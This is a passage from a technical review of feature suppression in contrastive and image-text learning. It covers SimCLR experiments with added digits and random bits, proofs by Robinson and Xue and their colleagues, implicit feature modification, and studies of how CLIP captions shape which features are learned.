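At the higher temperature, the small digit is barely more decodable than in an untrained network, while accuracy on the large digit stays around 99%. The test images contained only one digit, unlike the training images, but this does not explain the loss, because the supervised network still scored 99% under the same change. Crowding alone does not explain it either, because SimCLR's accuracy stayed at about 99% with up to eight digits of equal size on the canvas.

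For the second dataset, Chen and colleagues copied a handwritten digit to nine places in each ImageNet photo and varied how many different digit images they used. As this number grew, the digits became easier to decode and accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell sharply. The same change had little effect on supervised training with the ImageNet labels.

The third dataset adds random bits to each image as extra channels next to red, green and blue. Cropping and recoloring leave these channels unchanged, so the two views always share them. On the small CIFAR-10 photos, fewer than 15 added bits were enough to make the network ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses and larger batches did not prevent this. A lower temperature helped slightly but gave worse features when there were no added bits. The added bits affected a variational autoencoder far less.

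### Why a perfect solution can leave a feature out

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that even the best solution can suppress a feature, so these failures don't necessarily mean that training stopped short. Their proof assumes that the features are independent, that each is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the representation, and that the number of other images is unlimited.

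The proof starts with a network that copies one feature, such as color, into its representation and discards everything else. Both views of an image have identical representations, and the representations of different images are spread as evenly as possible, so no network can achieve a lower loss. The same holds for a network that copies only shape, so minimizing the loss does not favor one feature over the other, or learning both over learning one.

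Robinson and colleagues tested this on Trifeature, the images of colored and textured shapes that Hermann and Lampinen used to study supervised suppression. They left out the recoloring step so that the networks could use color as well as shape and texture. Across 33 networks with different settings, a lower contrastive loss was associated with better decoding of color but worse decoding of shape and texture. Lowering the training loss further can therefore make a representation worse for a particular task.

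Making the comparisons harder, either by lowering the temperature or by choosing other images that more closely resembled the first one, improved the features for shape and texture but worsened those for color. A second proof explains this trade-off by showing that if all the images in a comparison share a feature, that feature cannot help tell them apart, and the best solution drops it. In a similar experiment with digits pasted over photos of objects, training with easy comparisons left the objects less decodable than before.

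### Feature modification

To avoid this exchange, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. It shifts the partner's representation away from view i by a small amount ε and shifts all the others toward it, which weakens whatever the network currently uses to tell them apart. In the loss, the shift simply changes the similarities:

modified loss = −ln [ exp((s(i, partner) − ε) / τ) / (exp((s(i, partner) − ε) / τ) + Σ exp((s(i, other) + ε) / τ)) ].

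Training minimizes the average of the ordinary and modified losses. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, every other image counts e (about 2.7) times as much relative to the partner in the modified loss as in the ordinary one, so a feature that only narrowly separates the images no longer gives a low loss. The method requires no extra computation. "Modification" describes its aim better than its calculation, because the formula does not identify any particular feature.

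On Trifeature, the method improved decoding of color, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On photos overlaid with digits, it improved object decoding only slightly.

Gains on ordinary data were small. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (averaged over five runs) and from 69.0% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100. On lung scans from 9,180 people, the variance explained in one measure of breathing capacity rose from 56.6% to 61.5%, but not every outcome improved significantly. These datasets have no known competing feature, so the gains are not evidence that the method reversed suppression. Robinson and colleagues also note that the method is poorly suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts.

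### When suppression is provable

Robinson and colleagues proved that good and bad solutions can have the same loss, but their proof doesn't establish which one training finds. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied the solution with the smallest weights, which gradient descent may tend to favor. They used a linear network and a simplified contrastive loss.

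Each artificial example contains a class feature, a subclass feature and one of several irrelevant features, such as grass or forest in the background. If there are K features in total, an irrelevant feature appears in only 1 in K − 2 examples, so its variance is its squared strength divided by K − 2. When the representation has p dimensions and p is at most K, the smallest-weight solution keeps the p largest entries in the list

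1, class variance, subclass variance, irrelevant variances,

where the 1 stands for a constant term. It drops the class feature entirely if that feature is not among them, although other solutions with the same loss keep it.

For example, suppose p is 4, the class variance is 0.64, the subclass variance is 1, and the irrelevant variances are 1.13 and 0.72. The class feature ranks last of the five features by variance, so the network doesn't learn it. If the smaller irrelevant variance falls from 0.72 to 0.60, the network learns the class feature instead of that irrelevant one. The network learns the features that vary most between images, whether or not they help with a later task.

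A larger representation has room for every feature in this case, but not in the second case that Xue and colleagues analyze. There, each image has its own irrelevant feature, and the alterations slightly disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant one intact. The smallest-weight solution then drops the class feature regardless of the number of dimensions. Only alterations that also disturb the irrelevant feature can help.

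Experiments with deep networks also suggest that a larger representation helps. On CIFAR-100 images with one added random bit, widening a ResNet-18 from 4 to 128 units raised accuracy on the 20 broad classes from 23.5% to 57.4%. Because widening enlarges the whole network, this gain overstates the benefit of enlarging the representation alone. On handwritten digits, widening helped when a few random bits were added but not when 15 were.

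Labels can also help. Adding a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together images of the same class, raised accuracy on digits with random bits from 61.2% to 79.4%. But when Xue and colleagues trained a network with the supervised loss alone on the 20 broad classes, its ability to separate the 100 narrower ones improved for about 200 epochs and then declined.

### Why contrastive models still score well

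Contrastive pretraining came close to supervised pretraining in the earlier ResNet-50 comparison. This is compatible with suppression, because the features a network learns depend on which ones the two views share. In ordinary photos, the distribution of colors is often enough to match two crops of one image, and SimCLR learns much worse features without recoloring. Recoloring makes color a less reliable cue, so the network has to use more of the object. Good ImageNet scores show that the usual alterations suit ImageNet, but they are weak evidence that the same alterations would suit X-rays or satellite images, where other cues may survive.

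It is harder to explain why self-supervised networks kept the object feature in Shi and colleagues' pairs of digits and vehicles, while the supervised network did not. One difference is the amount of information an easy feature must supply. Knowing which of two digits is present settles a two-class label but only halves the number of candidates in a contrastive comparison. Handwriting could narrow the choice further, but cropping can remove a single digit from one of the views. The copies at nine places in the ImageNet photos are much harder to crop out. Supervised training is therefore more vulnerable to a simple two-valued cue, and contrastive training to a detailed cue that survives every alteration.

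In an example of the second case, *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports that SimCLR's loss on CIFAR-10 dropped quickly to zero when each image had its own watermark in the corner, and fell much more slowly without the watermarks.

### Matching numbers in photos and captions

CLIP uses a photo and its caption in place of the two views. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added a unique number to each photo and the same number to its captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, without image-text pretraining.

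The table shows the percentage of photos without numbers for which a model ranked a correct caption first. The last two columns show results for models trained with a remedy, either feature modification or a second task that reconstructs the caption's meaning from its representation.

| Model and dataset | No numbers in training | Numbers | Numbers, feature modification | Numbers, reconstruction |
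|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.9 | 73.8 | 64.0 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.5 | 13.9 | 23.4 | 18.9 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 41.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

Adding numbers to only the photos or only the captions did almost no harm, so the damage comes from having matching numbers in both. CLIP also performed worse than it had before fine-tuning. Feature modification helped CLIP but not VSE++, perhaps because CLIP already had other features it could use instead. Reconstruction helped both, although *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) describes a reconstruction loss as too computationally demanding at the scale of CLIP's pretraining.

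Bleeker and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that the models suppressed the other features, because it compares whole representations without fitting a new decoder. The models may still have represented the objects but given the numbers far more weight. The missing numbers may also have disturbed the comparison, as the blank halves did in the paired images.

### What the captions mention

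Real captions create a subtler problem because they omit most of what a photo shows. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) points out that an image doesn't determine which details its caption will include. The image network therefore does best by emphasizing whatever captions of such images usually mention, which is normally the main object.

One experiment used images of digits that varied in color, size, thickness and other properties. Five models each learned from captions that always mentioned one chosen property and sometimes mentioned others. Every model's representations were most sensitive to the property its captions always mentioned. When the captions listed more properties, the bias toward the digit shrank and accuracy rose, although the images stayed the same.

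The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention a property when the image shows it. Overall word frequency does not explain the bias, because captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of web images, mention attributes such as colors more often than objects.

However, a model that emphasizes objects can still retain attributes. Across 98 image-text models, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and accuracy on attributes. Models that recognized objects better also tended to recognize attributes better, and those trained on the largest datasets had less object bias. In Trifeature, by contrast, color and shape traded off directly.

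### Image-text models in 2025 and 2026

Short captions may cause this problem, but recent results are mixed on whether longer ones help. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP's performance tends to fall as the share of long, detailed captions in its training data grows. Adding a classification task based on the caption text helped CLIP make better use of the details.

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) offers one explanation. Long captions usually open with a one-sentence summary, which is often enough to match the photo, so the model learns little from the sentences that follow. Removing the summary and sampling from the other sentences improved retrieval with both long and short texts.

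Models may lose some details because the training task never requires them. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) examine why models confuse which attribute belongs to which object, for example mistaking a red car beside a blue house for a blue car beside a red house. A long caption usually contains enough other clues to identify the right photo without this information. They also blame the final pooling step, as Chew and Wang did for supervised networks.

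More training can even teach a model the wrong details. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) analyzes models that match medical scans with written reports. Many reports describe the same findings, but the loss counts only the report written for each scan as correct. Once a model has learned the findings, it can lower the loss further only by using cues such as the report's wording, markers at the edge of the scan or medical devices. A plain description of a disease contains none of these cues, so it may match the right scans less well after this further training.

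These studies mostly measure retrieval or classification from written descriptions, so they do not show how much of the neglected information a new decoder could recover. Their remedies change the captions or the training task. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) similarly attributes what an audio-text model learns more to the distinctions its training data requires than to the amount of data.
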